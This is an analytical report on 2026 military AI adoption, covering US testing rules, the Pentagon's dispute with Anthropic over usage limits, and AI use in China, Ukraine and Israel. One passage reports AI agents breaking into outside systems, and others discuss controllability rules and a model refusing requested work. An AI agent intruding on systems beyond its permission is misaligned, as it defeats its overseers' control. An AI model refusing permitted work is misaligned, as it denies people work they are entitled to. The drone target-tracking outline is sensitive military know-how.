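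OpenAI had just seen the government force a competitor's models off the market after they were released without its approval. On 12 June the Commerce Department had imposed export controls on Anthropic's Mythos 5 and its public version, Fable 5, and both stayed unavailable until Anthropic had worked with officials on their security. The Center for American Progress's *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* argues that this turned a voluntary scheme into what is in effect a licensing system. The Center is a liberal think tank and a frequent critic of Trump, but its inference is reasonable. The executive order creates no licence, but a company that knows officials can remove its product from sale has a strong reason to agree when they ask for early access.

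The export controls also temporarily cut off parts of the NSA from Mythos 5. An administration with a single plan to gain a cyber edge would presumably have exempted its own hackers, so the episode suggests that agencies were pursuing different aims. It also suggests that early access is easily lost when it depends on both a company and a trade regulator.

CAISI has weakened. In May, Commerce officials were resisting a White House proposal to put an evaluation centre inside the intelligence community, according to a Washington Post report described in Defense One's *‘It would be insane’ for spy agencies to lack early access* (2026). By November, CAISI had stopped publishing its research, had no permanent head and was reporting informally to a White House office, according to the Associated Press' *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety Are Reporting* (2026). Its new name is the Center for Advancing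 Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, which uses Trump's preferred term for AI. Its budget is $10 million a year, about an eighth of what its British counterpart gets.

That counterpart is the AI Security Institute, which is part of Britain's science ministry rather than an intelligence agency. In 2024 it and CAISI, both under earlier names, jointly tested an upgraded version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet before Anthropic released it. The institute's early access depends on the goodwill of American companies and, increasingly, of the US government. Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026) found it unclear whether foreign governments can be trusted partners, and Conner asks whether the framework stops companies from sharing models with them at all. If it does, the institute could lose early access to American models.

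### Seeking an edge or preparing to defend

An agency's behaviour depends on why it wants early access. It may want to do things its rivals cannot yet do, or it may expect everyone to have the same capability soon and want to repair its systems first.

| What to observe | If agencies mainly want an edge | If agencies mainly want to defend |
|---|---|---|
| Flaws they find in shared software | They keep many of them secret | They report most of them to the publisher |
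| Who gets the model next | A few hacking units | Hospitals, utilities and allies |
| Models that anyone can download | They care less, because rivals have them too | They care a great deal, because criminals have them too |

Some of the evidence fits the first motive. Representative Jim Himes, the senior Democrat on the House Intelligence Committee, said in May that it would be "insane" not to give the NSA "the most capable hacking tools". In late April the NSA had Mythos Preview but CISA, which has no hacking mission and much more to defend, did not, according to Axios' *How Cyber Command is building its AI cyber war playbook* (2026). That may reflect Anthropic's choices as much as the government's, since the White House was still negotiating for wider access. Some officials also wanted the government to have first access without any power to block a release (Axios' *New frontier of AI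 forces Trump's heavy hand* (2026)). Someone worried mainly about attacks on hospitals would have wanted the government to be able to block a release.

Leaving out open-weight models, which anyone can download and modify, is harder to explain as a defensive choice. Semafor puts the best open models less than a year behind the frontier, so many attackers will get these abilities from them. The government may have reasoned that it would already have seen the same abilities in closed models. It may also have had commercial reasons, since the National Cyber Director, Sean Cairncross, wants the rest of the world to adopt American open-source AI, according to Nextgov's *Top cyber official wants US open-source AI adopted worldwide* (2026). *Trump Admin Considering Expanding AI Framework to Open Models* (Mitchell, 2026) reported that officials told companies in August they were considering whether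 to include open models after all.

Other evidence fits a defensive purpose better. The NSA reportedly tried Mythos on its own systems before anyone else's. Trump's order also set up a clearinghouse to find software flaws and distribute repairs. It told officials to help rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities get security tools, including covered models where appropriate. On 2 December the NSA, CISA and the National Cyber Director's office warned that AI companies had made discoveries affecting some of the cryptography now in use. They saw no immediate, widespread threat, but they expected criminals and American adversaries to get such capabilities and urged faster upgrades before then (The Paypers' *ONCD, NSA, and CISA flag SI risks to cryptography*).

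Cyber Command, which conducts military operations in cyberspace, fits neither motive neatly. Brigadier General Reid Novotny, its chief AI officer, told Axios that he was building systems that could switch between models, in case operators wanted "an open-source made-in-China model". Such a model offers no exclusive advantage, because China has it too. Novotny seems to care more about using any good model quickly than about getting it first.

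One agency can also have both motives, since Mythos can help the NSA both repair American networks and break into foreign ones. The reported sequence of events suggests that the NSA was first interested in defence and grew more interested in attack as it learned what the model could do, but the reports rely largely on unnamed officials.

The best test of whether agencies want early access for defense or attack would be what they do with the flaws they find. Some evidence of this kind is already public in Europe. OpenAI's *Strengthening NATO and allied cyber defenses with AI* reports that the EU's cyber agency used OpenAI's models to find four vulnerabilities in software that EU institutions use, and that all four now have published fixes. The NSA could publish how many flaws it found with unreleased models, what share it reported to the software's publishers and how long it waited to report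 them, without describing any particular flaw. If it reported nearly all of them within days, the defensive explanation would be much more convincing, but if it withheld a large share until a rival had a comparable model, it would be hard to deny that the agency wanted early access for attack.

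## Whether haste lowers testing standards and limits on use

When a rival seems close, a force has more to lose from each month of testing, so even a careful commander has a reason to test less. The timing example showed this, and models of safety under competition also support it. People disagree about whether rivalry actually leads defence bodies to accept less assurance, meaning evidence that a system works as intended and that people can keep it under control. Critics see haste throughout the Pentagon's orders of 2026, but Trump says in the June memorandum published by the White House that his administration will speed up buying and deployment "while maintaining rigorous oversight".

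Both views could be partly right, because some ways of speeding up approval sacrifice evidence about a tool and others don't. The Navy can get a tool sooner, with no loss of evidence, by accepting a test the Army has already run on the same software. A commander who fields the tool before testers have finished also saves time, but the force then has less evidence about it.

### The January memo and the power to waive rules

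In his January memo, Hegseth told the Pentagon to accept that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment", because military AI would be a race for the foreseeable future. Critics fear this reasoning. He ranked the two risks the same way for every system and did not say how much imperfection he would tolerate.

In the same memo, which the Department of War released, Hegseth listed "test and evaluation and certification" among the "blockers" that officials must eliminate, alongside slow hiring and contracting. He told them to approach risk trade-offs as if the country were at war. The Barrier Removal Board cannot waive statutes, which require some testing, including the operational tests that major weapons programmes must complete before full production. But few AI tools are major weapons programmes, and most of the rules for testing them are Pentagon policy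 rather than statute.

Some of the work Hegseth wanted to remove is duplication. He asked for "reciprocity" in authorizations to operate, meaning that one office accepts another's security approval, and little evidence is lost that way. His rule that new models reach users within 30 days of release leaves testers less time, unless they get the model early. In the timing example, where three months of testing halves an 8 per cent chance of serious failure, one month would reduce it only to about 6.3 per cent.

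In 2025 Hegseth had also cut the staff of the Pentagon's operational test office by roughly half. The office judges whether weapons work in realistic conditions, and it is independent of the services that buy them. The cut is weak evidence that competition over AI made Hegseth want less testing, because it affected the testing of ships and aircraft as well as software, and he justified it as removing redundant work. But it leaves fewer independent testers for AI products that change every few months.

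A later order on defences against drones shows how an approval process can favour speed. Under a memo that Hegseth signed on 28 September 2026, commanders must weigh the risk of delay alongside the risk of using a system. Officials who reject a request must sign an explanation and send it to a central task force. If they do not answer within 30 days, the requester notifies Hegseth's office. ExecutiveGov's *Hegseth's Memo Targets Barriers to Counter-UAS Employment* describes no matching duty to explain an approval, so an unsure official will find it easier to approve a request than to reject it.

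Other parts of the order only save time. A service may not repeat a safety review of the same system for the same use unless a material change creates new risk. Lawyers should generally finish reviewing a weapon within ten days of getting the information they need. Interim approvals rest on less evidence, but officials may grant them only when testing suggests that the risk is low or manageable. According to the St. Kitts Nevis Observer's *Department of War Accelerates Counter-UAS Employment to Defend American Airspace Sovereignty*, the memo does not authorise breaking the law or compromising safety. Drones already threaten bases, so the harm from delay is easier to establish for counter-drone systems than for an office chatbot.

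### What Directive 3000.09 requires

The Pentagon's main policy on autonomous weapons is Directive 3000.09, first issued in 2012. It defines an autonomous weapon as one that, "once activated, can select and engage targets without further intervention by a human operator", as the Federation of American Scientists reported at the time. The directive does not ban such weapons, but it requires that commanders and operators be able to exercise appropriate levels of human judgement over the use of force, a phrase that can be interpreted broadly.

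Every weapon must go through extensive testing. Senior officials must also review an autonomous weapon before development and again before deployment, unless it is exempt, according to the War Department's account of the policy. One exemption covers defences that a crew supervises, such as those that shoot down missiles approaching a ship. The policy's first major revision, in 2023, kept the senior reviews and created a working group to support them (DefenseScoop's *Pentagon updates guidance for development, fielding and employment of autonomous weapon systems* (2023)).

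The directive lets the deputy secretary waive the senior reviews in cases of urgent military need. A legislative provision summarised by AGORA, a database of AI laws and policies, would require the Pentagon to notify Congress of any waiver within 30 days, giving the reason for it, its expected duration and a description of the weapon. Congress could then check whether officials were claiming urgency for weapons that were only behind schedule.

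In a June memorandum, Trump ordered a revision of the directive within 90 days, by 3 September, and a review every year after that. The stated aim is the "deliberate adoption" of AI systems that respect the chain of command, and he did not ask for weaker rules. No revised text was publicly known by early December, so the 2023 version apparently still applied.

A revision of the directive could make its rules stricter. The directive does not set out specific testing protocols for AI, according to NOTUS's *The U.S. Military's AI Policy Is Up For Debate*. Tan (2026), in *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul*, argues that people cannot agree on what "autonomous weapon" means and that an update could fix this. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* proposes treating the software that combines sensor data and selects targets as a weapon system. Maven does not fit the present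 definition because a person orders each strike. At Minab, the Tomahawks appear to have hit the building their users had chosen, so a review of the missile alone would have found nothing wrong. A review of the targeting process might have examined whether the software could detect an outdated record.

The clearest official link between rivals' progress in AI and looser human control is in the Pentagon's doctrine on choosing targets, which it revised in April 2026 without announcing the change. NDTV's *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*, a Bloomberg story, quotes a new chapter on the future, which warns that the speed of war and adversaries' advances in AI "may require the joint force to adopt completely autonomous systems". It describes a shift from systems in which a human initiates actions to ones in which AI initiates them and a human monitors.

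The chapter is a forecast and doesn't give commanders permission to use such a system now. It also warns of serious moral and legal dilemmas and calls for unambiguous ethical guidelines, but doesn't supply any. The Pentagon responded that a human is always in the loop for critical operational decisions and that its AI does not select or strike targets by itself. The Joint Staff said the revision took several years and also drew on exercises and wargames, so it was not simply a reaction to China's latest models. Even so, the chapter accepts the argument that a faster enemy could force people out of the decision. If officers plan on that basis, they may buy weapons that work only when nobody intervenes.

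### Assurance in the June memorandum

Trump's June memorandum is the best evidence that standards have not simply declined. It requires national security agencies to ensure that their AI is reliable, robust, steerable and controllable, and defines each term. A reliable system performs as required under given conditions, and a robust one keeps performing outside the conditions its operators expected. A steerable system's internal behaviour can be shaped towards chosen objectives, and a controllable system can be monitored and corrected.

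Officials had until 3 October to send the White House science adviser and the National Cyber Director standard methods for testing AI, and to produce a joint strategy for managing its risks. The plans also include a test range for national security uses, if Congress funds it. None of these measures specifies how reliable a model must be, and the memorandum leaves that judgement to the agencies. A model that fails one time in 50 might be reliable enough to summarise reports but far too unreliable to identify aircraft.

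Commentators have judged the change very differently. The Council on Foreign Relations' *What Trump's National Security AI Memo Gets Right and Leaves Unresolved* calls the standard precise. It notes that Biden's framework sent voluntary tests of frontier models through a civilian standards body, whereas Trump's brings testing in-house and makes assurance a term of the contract. Small Wars Journal observes that the memorandum keeps its predecessor's language on accountability but drops several layers of review before deployment. The Electronic Privacy Information Center's *White House Publishes National Security Presidential Memorandum, Removing Guardrails on AI* (2026) is harsher, saying that the memorandum pays "lip service" to constitutional rights.

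Both readings can be true, because an agency can define a good system more clearly while fewer outsiders check whether its systems meet that definition. In-house testers may know the mission better and can see classified data, but they work for leaders whom Hegseth has told to move fast.

The memorandum's section on accountability bars agencies from using AI for censorship, ideological bias or "unauthorized or unlawful" surveillance, and it keeps commanders at every level responsible for compliance. Trump rescinded Biden's guidance, including its bans on particular uses, so agencies now depend more on existing law and on their own lawyers' reading of it. The Council on Foreign Relations asks whether the company, the executive, the courts or Congress will decide what counts as lawful.

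Adoption was sometimes slower than ordered. The Pentagon promised Grok for early 2026 but did not add it to GenAI.mil until 31 August, along with ChatGPT. Months of security checks may explain much of the delay, though negotiations over terms could also have contributed. Officials could presumably have connected a commercial chatbot much sooner if they had been willing to drop every safeguard.

The Pentagon has also added conditions on using AI to write software. The new rules, signed by its chief information officer, Kirsten Davies, took effect on 8 September. Developers must treat AI-written code as unverified and review it about as rigorously as human-written code. A human must approve any AI-made change to functions that affect security or safety. Teams must also record which models they used, so that investigators can trace faults later. According to MeriTalk, the same document calls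 AI-assisted development "a significant force multiplier", so the Pentagon evidently considers the checks compatible with speed.

### The dispute with Anthropic

In his January memo, Hegseth also told the Pentagon to use models free from supplier usage policies that might restrict lawful military applications. He gave officials 180 days to write "any lawful use" terms into every contract for AI services.

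The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic had started earlier. According to the company's court filing, the Pentagon began using Claude under a government-specific policy in March 2025 and asked that September for permission for "all lawful uses". Anthropic says it then agreed to drop all its restrictions except those on mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare (The Vanguard USA's *Anthropic seeks D.C. Circuit rehearing on supply chain label*).

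On 24 February 2026, Hegseth met Anthropic's head, Dario Amodei, and gave him until 27 February to accept the Pentagon's terms. Anthropic refused on 26 February. On 3 March, Hegseth formally determined that using Claude in Pentagon systems posed a significant supply chain risk, and on 6 March, the Pentagon's chief information officer ordered Claude's removal within 180 days. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) takes these dates from the appeals court's opinion.

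Both sides have serious arguments. The Pentagon maintained that defence software must be available for "all lawful purposes", and it feared that people could die if a model refused a request during an operation. A company that can choose among lawful missions also has a veto that voters did not give it. But Anthropic's exclusions were narrow, and the law only loosely limits the two uses they covered, autonomous weapons and surveillance. American policy allows autonomous weapons once they pass review, and lawyers disagree about how much surveillance is legal. A supplier may also know better than its customer how often its model makes mistakes, in which case a ban on autonomous weapons is partly a safety limit.

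Hegseth used two laws, and Anthropic challenged them in different courts. Mondaq's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Exclusion Of Anthropic From DOW Supply Chain Under FASCSA* compares the two laws.

| | Defence procurement law (10 U.S.C. 3252) | Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act |
|---|---|---|
| Whose conduct can create the risk | An "adversary" | "Any person" |
| Court | Federal district court in northern California | Court of Appeals for the D.C. Circuit |
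| Ruling | 27 August: designation invalid, permanent injunction | 25 September: exclusion upheld by two votes to one |
| Latest known position | Injunction in force | Request for rehearing pending on 20 November |

The California judge also found that the designation was unconstitutional retaliation against Anthropic for speaking publicly about AI policy, according to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026). The appeals court, in its own case, concluded instead that the cause was Anthropic's refusal of a contract term.

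The appeals court asked only whether Hegseth's decision was reasonable. It cited an agency where Claude had declined to help researchers, and Anthropic's objection that one operation under consideration would break its terms (Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War's Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026)). The government had abandoned its claim that Anthropic could manipulate the model after delivery, but the majority considered it enough that Anthropic trained the model. The majority also found that the Pentagon had skipped legally required steps before the exclusion, but that following them would not have changed the outcome. Judge Karen Henderson dissented and would have required malicious intent.

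Anthropic asked for a rehearing on 13 October, arguing that the majority had turned a law about hostile foreign actors into one that could apply to every government contractor. The administration opposed the request on 18 November (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Morse (2026) expects the full court to take the case because it has reversed rulings that favored the executive in three major cases since 2018 (*The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*). Meanwhile the exclusion stands, and the Pentagon can order its contractors to remove Claude from the work they do for it.

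The 180 days ended in early September, with the migration about 90 per cent complete by Emil Michael's estimate. Vincent reported that Michael expected to finish by the end of the month and said that depending on a single model had been a mistake regardless of the dispute, because the supplier might fall behind the frontier.

The Pentagon seems to have valued control over use more than getting the best model quickly. It spent more than six months moving to other suppliers rather than accept the two exclusions, even though Claude was the only frontier model then running on classified networks and the United States was about to go to war with Iran.

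Some facts weaken the case that the Pentagon put control ahead of speed. It could keep using Claude while it arranged replacements, so it gave up less than it would have under an immediate ban. It also exempted the NSA's work with Mythos Preview, so it did not put control ahead of capability in every case. If the California judge was right that the decision was retaliation, anger at a critic may explain it better than how the Pentagon ranked speed and control.

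Wanting control is also consistent with fearing a rival, since a general who expects a war with China has good reason to want a model that no company can withdraw during the fighting. In June, Trump made this a general policy with a memorandum that tells agencies to ensure that no company can prevent the use of an AI system their missions depend on, or materially change it without the government's knowledge and approval. As far as the law allows, agencies must end contracts with companies that repeatedly act against the memorandum's policies, though they may grant waivers of up to a year. The ban on unapproved changes also helps testers, because an unannounced update could invalidate earlier test results.

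"Any lawful use" terms remove suppliers' power to refuse a use, though they do not shorten any test. This leaves the Pentagon's own rules as the main barrier to premature use, so the revision of Directive 3000.09 matters more than it would have if suppliers had kept their exclusions.

### After the agent incidents of 2026

Between July and September 2026, AI agents broke into outside systems, and in September OpenAI paused training of its latest models. The agents did things they should never have done, which is one side of the "always/never dilemma". Trump's requirement that AI be controllable covers such behaviour, but the Pentagon's most forceful action against a supplier in 2026 concerned the other side. It excluded Anthropic because Claude might not always act when ordered.

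The Pentagon's public orders in those months mostly favoured speed. On 30 September, days after OpenAI's pause, Hegseth announced an Autonomous Warfare Command to build and provide autonomous systems across the forces. "The pace of war is changing faster than the process to support it," he said, according to The Straits Times' *Pentagon creates ‘Autowarcom’ to expand AI and drone capabilities*. His memo of the same day created Project Agincourt, which is to prepare the command by October 2027 and try out a buying process built around rapid testing and fielding. At the end of November, Pentagon leaders issued a further memo with near-term deadlines, as Vincent (2026) reported in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*. In September, Cameron Stanley had also objected to a slowdown.

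The new rules on AI-written software are the closest to an added condition. They would help against an agent that inserts dangerous code, but Davies signed them on 31 August, before OpenAI's pause, and such instructions usually take months to draft. MeriTalk's account does not connect them to the incidents.

The drone orders don't prove that the Pentagon ignored the danger. A drone that recognises vehicles has little in common with a frontier model that can plan a break-in, so a problem with the model is no reason to stop buying the drone. The incidents are more relevant to the Pentagon's plan, announced in June, for a network of AI agents to help with battle management and targeting. Officials may have restricted those agents on classified networks without saying so. OpenAI's pause may slow the Pentagon anyway, because the 30-day rule applies only after a company releases a model.

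The Vanguard USA mentions a Senate bill on incident reporting by the Pentagon's large AI suppliers, which could at least make such failures harder to hide. Other plans could weaken independent testing. National Law Review's *Pentagon Seeks to Advance Autonomous Warfare Through Project Agincourt* lists a joint task force that would handle operational testing, training and deployment. A Senate proposal would give a similar new command its own authority over operational tests. Both plans would bring testers closer to users, which often improves a test, but officers responsible for fielding autonomous weapons quickly would also judge whether the weapons were ready. The Army plans to speed up the fielding of autonomous artillery and combat vehicles by fiscal 2028. Unless those weapons qualify for an exemption, senior officials will have to complete the reviews in Directive 3000.09 by then, postpone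 the weapons or waive the reviews.

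## Adoption in China, Ukraine, Israel, Britain and NATO

If rivalry makes states adopt AI early, other states with dangerous rivals should be hurrying too. If the rush comes mainly from American politics and companies, other armed forces should mostly be waiting, or buying what the Pentagon has already tried. Official statements don't help much to distinguish these explanations, because most defence ministries now claim to want AI quickly. Purchases and battlefield use are better evidence, though China hides most of its use and most of what outsiders know about Israel's use comes from leaks.

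### "Intelligentized" warfare in China

Chinese military writers divide the modernisation of the People's Liberation Army (PLA) into three overlapping phases. Mechanization brings in modern machinery, and informatization connects it through networks and data. Intelligentization, which Xi Jinping told the PLA to speed up in 2017, means using AI to analyse the data so that commanders can decide faster and strike more precisely. One aim is to find the sensors, command posts and communication links that hold an enemy force together and destroy them first. The term remains deliberately vague, according to *China's Military AI Roadblocks* (Bresnick, 2024), and the PLA has not published official guidance on how it would fight this way.

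China's stated reason for adopting military AI is rivalry with the United States. Lieutenant General Liu Guozhi, formerly of China's top military body, called intelligentization a "rare opportunity" to overtake competitors. RAND (2026), which analysed more than 100 articles from Chinese military journals, describes AI as central to the PLA's goal of matching or surpassing American forces by mid-century. The American analyst Josh Baughman concluded that China sees a need to be a "first mover (or close follower)" in generative AI on the battlefield, according to *How China's PLA Could Use Tech Like ChatGPT* in Air & Space Forces Magazine. As a close follower, China could learn from the first mover's mistakes.

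The PLA also doubts its officers' judgement, and *China's Military AI Wish List* (Probasco, Bresnick and McFaul, 2026) suggests that this is partly why it wants AI to advise them.

### What the PLA buys, and from whom

The best public evidence comes from *Pulling Back the Curtain on China's Military-Civil Fusion*, published by Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET). McFaul, Bresnick and Chou (2025) collected 2,857 notices of AI-related contracts that the PLA awarded in 2023 and 2024. They counted anything that supports AI-enabled or autonomous technology, from language models and drones to logistics systems. The 2,090 notices that included a price totaled $535.5 million, an average of about $256,000. That two-year total is below the $800 million ceiling on the Pentagon's four agreements of 2025, but far above the $8 million the Pentagon committed when it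 signed them.

State-owned companies still get most of the money. Among the 338 organisations that won at least two contracts, state-owned companies received $242.9 million, an average of about $747,000 a contract. Firms that report no state ownership won the most contracts, 764, but these averaged only $170,000. The Chinese Academy of Sciences and its institutes won 92 contracts, and the leading state-owned company, the electronics group CETC, won 90. Among firms reporting no state ownership, iFlytek Digital won the most contracts, 20, including one for a system that processes and translates speech.

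Private firms were already selling AI to the PLA in 2020, although McFaul and colleagues describe them as an emerging class. *Harnessed Lightning*, an earlier CSET study of contracts from that year, found that most of the 273 AI equipment suppliers it identified were private technology companies founded after 2010. The large contracts, however, still go to the old defence groups.

The awards also do not show a sudden rush. The PLA published 1,039 notices between May and December 2023 and 1,249 in the same months of 2024, a rise of 20 per cent. (McFaul and colleagues give 16 per cent, which does not match their own counts.) Their value rose by 12.5 per cent. China's official defence budget grew by 7.2 per cent in 2024, so visible AI spending grew faster than the budget, but not dramatically.

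Requests for bids reveal more about what the PLA wants. Probasco and colleagues examined more than 9,000 from the same two years. In many, the PLA sought help finding American ships and submarines or countering American space systems. In one, it sought a way to control more than 80 aircraft at once from over 200 miles away. One would expect such requests if rivalry with the United States drives the spending.

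Many of the requests also set deadlines of three to six months. Most requests were small and none was for a major weapon, so Probasco and colleagues think the PLA was experimenting and expected many of the projects to fail. But many requests required bidders to have been in business for at least three years, which shuts out young companies, so the PLA probably did not put speed above everything else.

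### DeepSeek and other models in Chinese tenders

The PLA sought language models before the Chinese company DeepSeek became famous. In October 2024 a military office network sought GLM models from Zhipu, another Chinese company, according to a US congressional report described in IANS's *China's military sought DeepSeek for cyber drills* (2026). DeepSeek released its R1 reasoning model in January 2025, and military buyers soon began requesting the company's models by name.

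*The National Security Case for Limiting China's Access to Advanced U.S. Compute*, by McFaul and Bresnick, gives several examples. In March 2025 a unit in Anhui province requested a training ground for cyber operations that could work with DeepSeek and carry out "intelligent attack". In August another unit requested a DeepSeek system for translation, drafting documents, comparing images and analysing flight paths. Another request was for a system to command groups of unmanned vehicles. The congressional committees cite a notice dated 10 July for a cyber range with almost the same wording as the Anhui request, so both may be for the same project.

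Cheung and Lau (2025), in *DeepSeek Use in PRC Military and Public Security Systems*, found dozens of procurement documents in six months for tools based on DeepSeek. The platform they searched posts about 25,000 notices a day, so this is a tiny share of Chinese military buying. Reuters found a dozen tenders that named DeepSeek and one that named Alibaba's Qwen, but could not verify every tender that Cheung and Lau's institute had seen (Reuters, in Taipei Times, 2025). DeepSeek was evidently the favourite in 2025, though a January 2026 notice was for servers that could run both models.

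The dates give a rough estimate of how long the PLA takes to field a model. If the Anhui unit gave its supplier the usual three to six months from March 2025, the system would have arrived between June and September, five to eight months after R1 came out. With American companies about eight months ahead, American forces would be using the better model only if the Pentagon fielded its own in less than 13 to 16 months. The Pentagon would easily do so if it followed Hegseth's 30-day rule. But the estimate favors China, because it assumes the supplier delivered on time and the system worked.

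Chinese military researchers also learn directly from American models, so China benefits in part from an American lead in models. *Chinese military researchers tap US AI models to train defense systems* (Baptista, 2026) reports on more than 80 papers and patents, including work in which researchers trained their own systems on the answers of American models.

The PLA also seeks American chips. In May 2025 one of its laboratories asked for sixteen Nvidia H100 chips, which need a US licence for export to China. The research firm WireScreen found about 500 attempts to obtain Nvidia hardware in 3,800 Chinese military records from 2019 to 2025, according to Tom's Hardware's *Chinese military has been acquiring Nvidia chips, even post-Washington export controls*. An Nvidia spokesman replied that advanced AI systems use at least a hundred thousand chips. That is a good answer to the fear that the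 PLA is training frontier models on smuggled hardware, but it does little to address the more likely uses, because sixteen chips are enough to run a model that somebody else has trained.

### What Chinese experts worry about

Bresnick read 59 Chinese articles from 2020 to 2022 that discuss obstacles to military AI. PLA officers or researchers wrote 20 of them, and defence engineers and academics wrote most of the rest. Their most striking complaints are about data. Some military records exist only on paper, and the services struggle to share what they have. China has not fought a war in over four decades, so it has little combat data for training AI weapons, and its exercises are a poor substitute. The writers also worry about slow and fragile communication links, inferior sensors, weak testing standards, and systems whose reasoning nobody can explain.

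Most of the Chinese writers believe that the United States is ahead, while many American officials fear that China is about to overtake it. Experts on each side can therefore use the other's progress to argue for moving faster, as the security dilemma predicts. The Chinese writers expect military AI to encourage pre-emptive strikes and arms racing, but they still want China to develop it.

These articles predate the rush to adopt language models, but more recent Chinese writing is also cautious. Cheung and Lau found experts at an army academy who consider R1 too large for small drones and prefer a smaller version, though it reasons less deeply and sometimes assigns targets too aggressively. Recorded Future (2025) thinks the PLA fears that foreign agencies will plant convincing AI-made falsehoods for its intelligence tools to collect. Recorded Future also found a Chinese contractor that claims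 to have already supplied the PLA with a DeepSeek-based model for sorting public information.

None of this shows how much AI Chinese forces use. Public tenders leave out secret purchases, which probably include the most important ones. They also over-represent small experiments, because the PLA advertises openly when it wants bids from companies it does not already know. Tenders and awards record what the PLA wanted and what it contracted for, but Probasco and colleagues could not tell whether any of the systems worked or whether units adopted them. The congressional committees identified no live operation in which the PLA had used DeepSeek. The original requests have disappeared from the internet, so other researchers cannot easily check the CSET analysis.

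### Ukraine and the last 500 metres

Ukraine has the strongest reason of any state to adopt AI quickly, because it is losing soldiers while it waits. Failures at the front also do comparatively little harm, because a drone that misses usually hits a field. The earlier timing example implies that Ukraine should field new drone software almost at once.

Ukraine uses AI in its drones mostly to overcome jamming. A pilot steers a small attack drone by watching its camera feed. As the drone drops towards its target, hills and trees block the radio signal and Russian jammers drown it out, so the pilot loses control in the last few seconds, when accuracy matters most. A Ukrainian official told Reuters in 2024 that most units hit their targets with only 30 to 50 per cent of their drones, and new pilots with as few as 10 per cent, according to The Christian Science Monitor. He named jamming as the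 main cause.

Onboard target tracking removes the need for a signal at the end of the flight. In its simplest form it works like this:

1. While the radio link still works, the pilot marks the target on the screen.
2. Software on the drone stores what that part of the picture looks like.
3. A small onboard computer searches each new frame from the camera for the same pattern.
4. If the pattern has moved to the left of the frame, the drone steers left, and it keeps correcting until it hits.

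Jamming can stop the pilot from getting close enough for the first step, but it cannot interrupt the last three because they happen inside the drone. Smoke, trees or a decoy can also break the lock or move it to the wrong object. More advanced drones navigate without satellite signals by comparing the roads and rivers below them with stored satellite images, according to Euromaidan Press, which draws on an account from Ukraine's defence ministry.

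According to Forces News, the drone flies itself for only the last 500 metres, which takes 18 seconds at 100 kilometres an hour. Under the Pentagon's definition, an autonomous weapon selects its own targets, so a drone that only follows a target marked by its pilot would not qualify. Some Ukrainian systems can also recognise military equipment by themselves, which brings them closer to meeting the definition if no person confirms the target.

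### How many drones, and how often they hit

Ukraine's forces use more than 70 systems with AI and computer vision to strike targets, and more than 200 Ukrainian companies make drones with AI, according to *Smart weapons*, by Ukraine's Ministry of Defence. A state marketplace offers military units 46 AI products. The ministry wants every drone at the front to have AI and computer vision, which implies that many do not yet have them.

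No public source gives the share of Ukraine's drones that carry AI guidance modules. The Australian Army Research Centre puts Ukrainian production at about 5,000 drones in 2022 and 4.5 million small attack drones in 2025. One module maker, NORDA Dynamics, has reportedly delivered more than 50,000. That is a large number by the standards of any other armed force, but it would equip only about one in 90 of the drones Ukraine built in 2025. The true share is higher because other companies also make modules.

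Trench Art, a newsletter on the war, dates the large-scale use of AI guidance to 2025 for short-range drones and 2026 for longer-range strike drones. In June 2025, the Institute for the Study of War's *The Battlefield AI Revolution Is Not Here Yet* was sceptical that AI had already transformed the battlefield. The two accounts can both be right if AI guidance spread quickly after that, or if its widespread use does not amount to a revolution.

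The official who gave Reuters the hit rates predicted that AI would raise them to around 80 per cent. Nobody has published a trial that confirms this, but pilots believe the technology helps. One told Reuters that he had struck what looked like a tank about 20 kilometres away and would have had "absolutely no way" of reaching it without AI guidance (The Gaze's *AI Targeting Systems Boost Accuracy of Ukrainian Frontline Drones*).

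Guidance can be worth buying even if it improves accuracy only slightly. Suppose a drone costs $500 and hits 40 per cent of the time, so that each hit costs $1,250. A module that adds $50 and raises the hit rate to 80 per cent would cut the cost per hit to about $690. The module would pay for itself even if it raised the rate only to 44 per cent. A Ukrainian commander can therefore reasonably adopt it on limited evidence, but a general choosing a system to warn of nuclear attack needs stronger evidence.

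Ukraine is also trying AI against the long-range Shahed-type drones that Russia launches at its cities. Its interceptors made dozens of AI-assisted strikes on them between November 2025 and June 2026, according to a New York Times report by Maria Varenikova that JL (2026) reposted. Russia was launching thousands of long-range drones a month in 2025, so these interceptions had made little difference by June 2026.

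The way Ukraine buys drones speeds adoption. Units earn points for confirmed hits and can spend them on equipment, so demand soon shifts to guidance modules that work. Ukraine claims 819,737 drone strikes in 2025, according to Army Technology (2026). Units have an interest in a high count, and the total includes drones without AI, so it is weak evidence of what AI contributes. But the scheme gives commanders quick feedback, which peacetime armies badly lack. The drawback is that soldiers and mechanics have to cope with dozens of different systems.

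### Russia's response

Russia has the technology too. In May 2025, Russian developers announced that they had begun serial production of the Tyuvik, a light attack drone that flies itself to a target its operator has chosen, less than a year after first showing it in June 2024. Ukrainian forces had demonstrated drones with machine vision only in March 2024, and they had been trying to match a Russian drone, the Lancet-3, so it is hard to say which side was first.

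From 2024, Russian forces also countered jamming by flying large numbers of drones that trail a thin fibre-optic cable, which gives the pilot a clear picture all the way to the target. Ukraine soon copied the idea. The cable limits a drone's range and can snag, but it lets a force without good AI hit targets despite heavy jamming.

The war therefore offers little evidence that adopting drone guidance first gives a lasting advantage, but much more that adopting it last puts a force at a serious disadvantage. In 2026, a unit without guided drones or cables would lose many of its drones to jamming, while a unit with them would only be about even with the Russians opposite.

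### Target generation in Israel

Israel's armed forces have used AI to propose targets since at least 2021, because their air force could strike targets faster than analysts could find them. Aviv Kochavi, their former chief of staff, told the Israeli news site Ynet in 2023 that intelligence officers had once produced about 50 targets in Gaza a year, and that a machine produced 100 in a day during the 2021 war.

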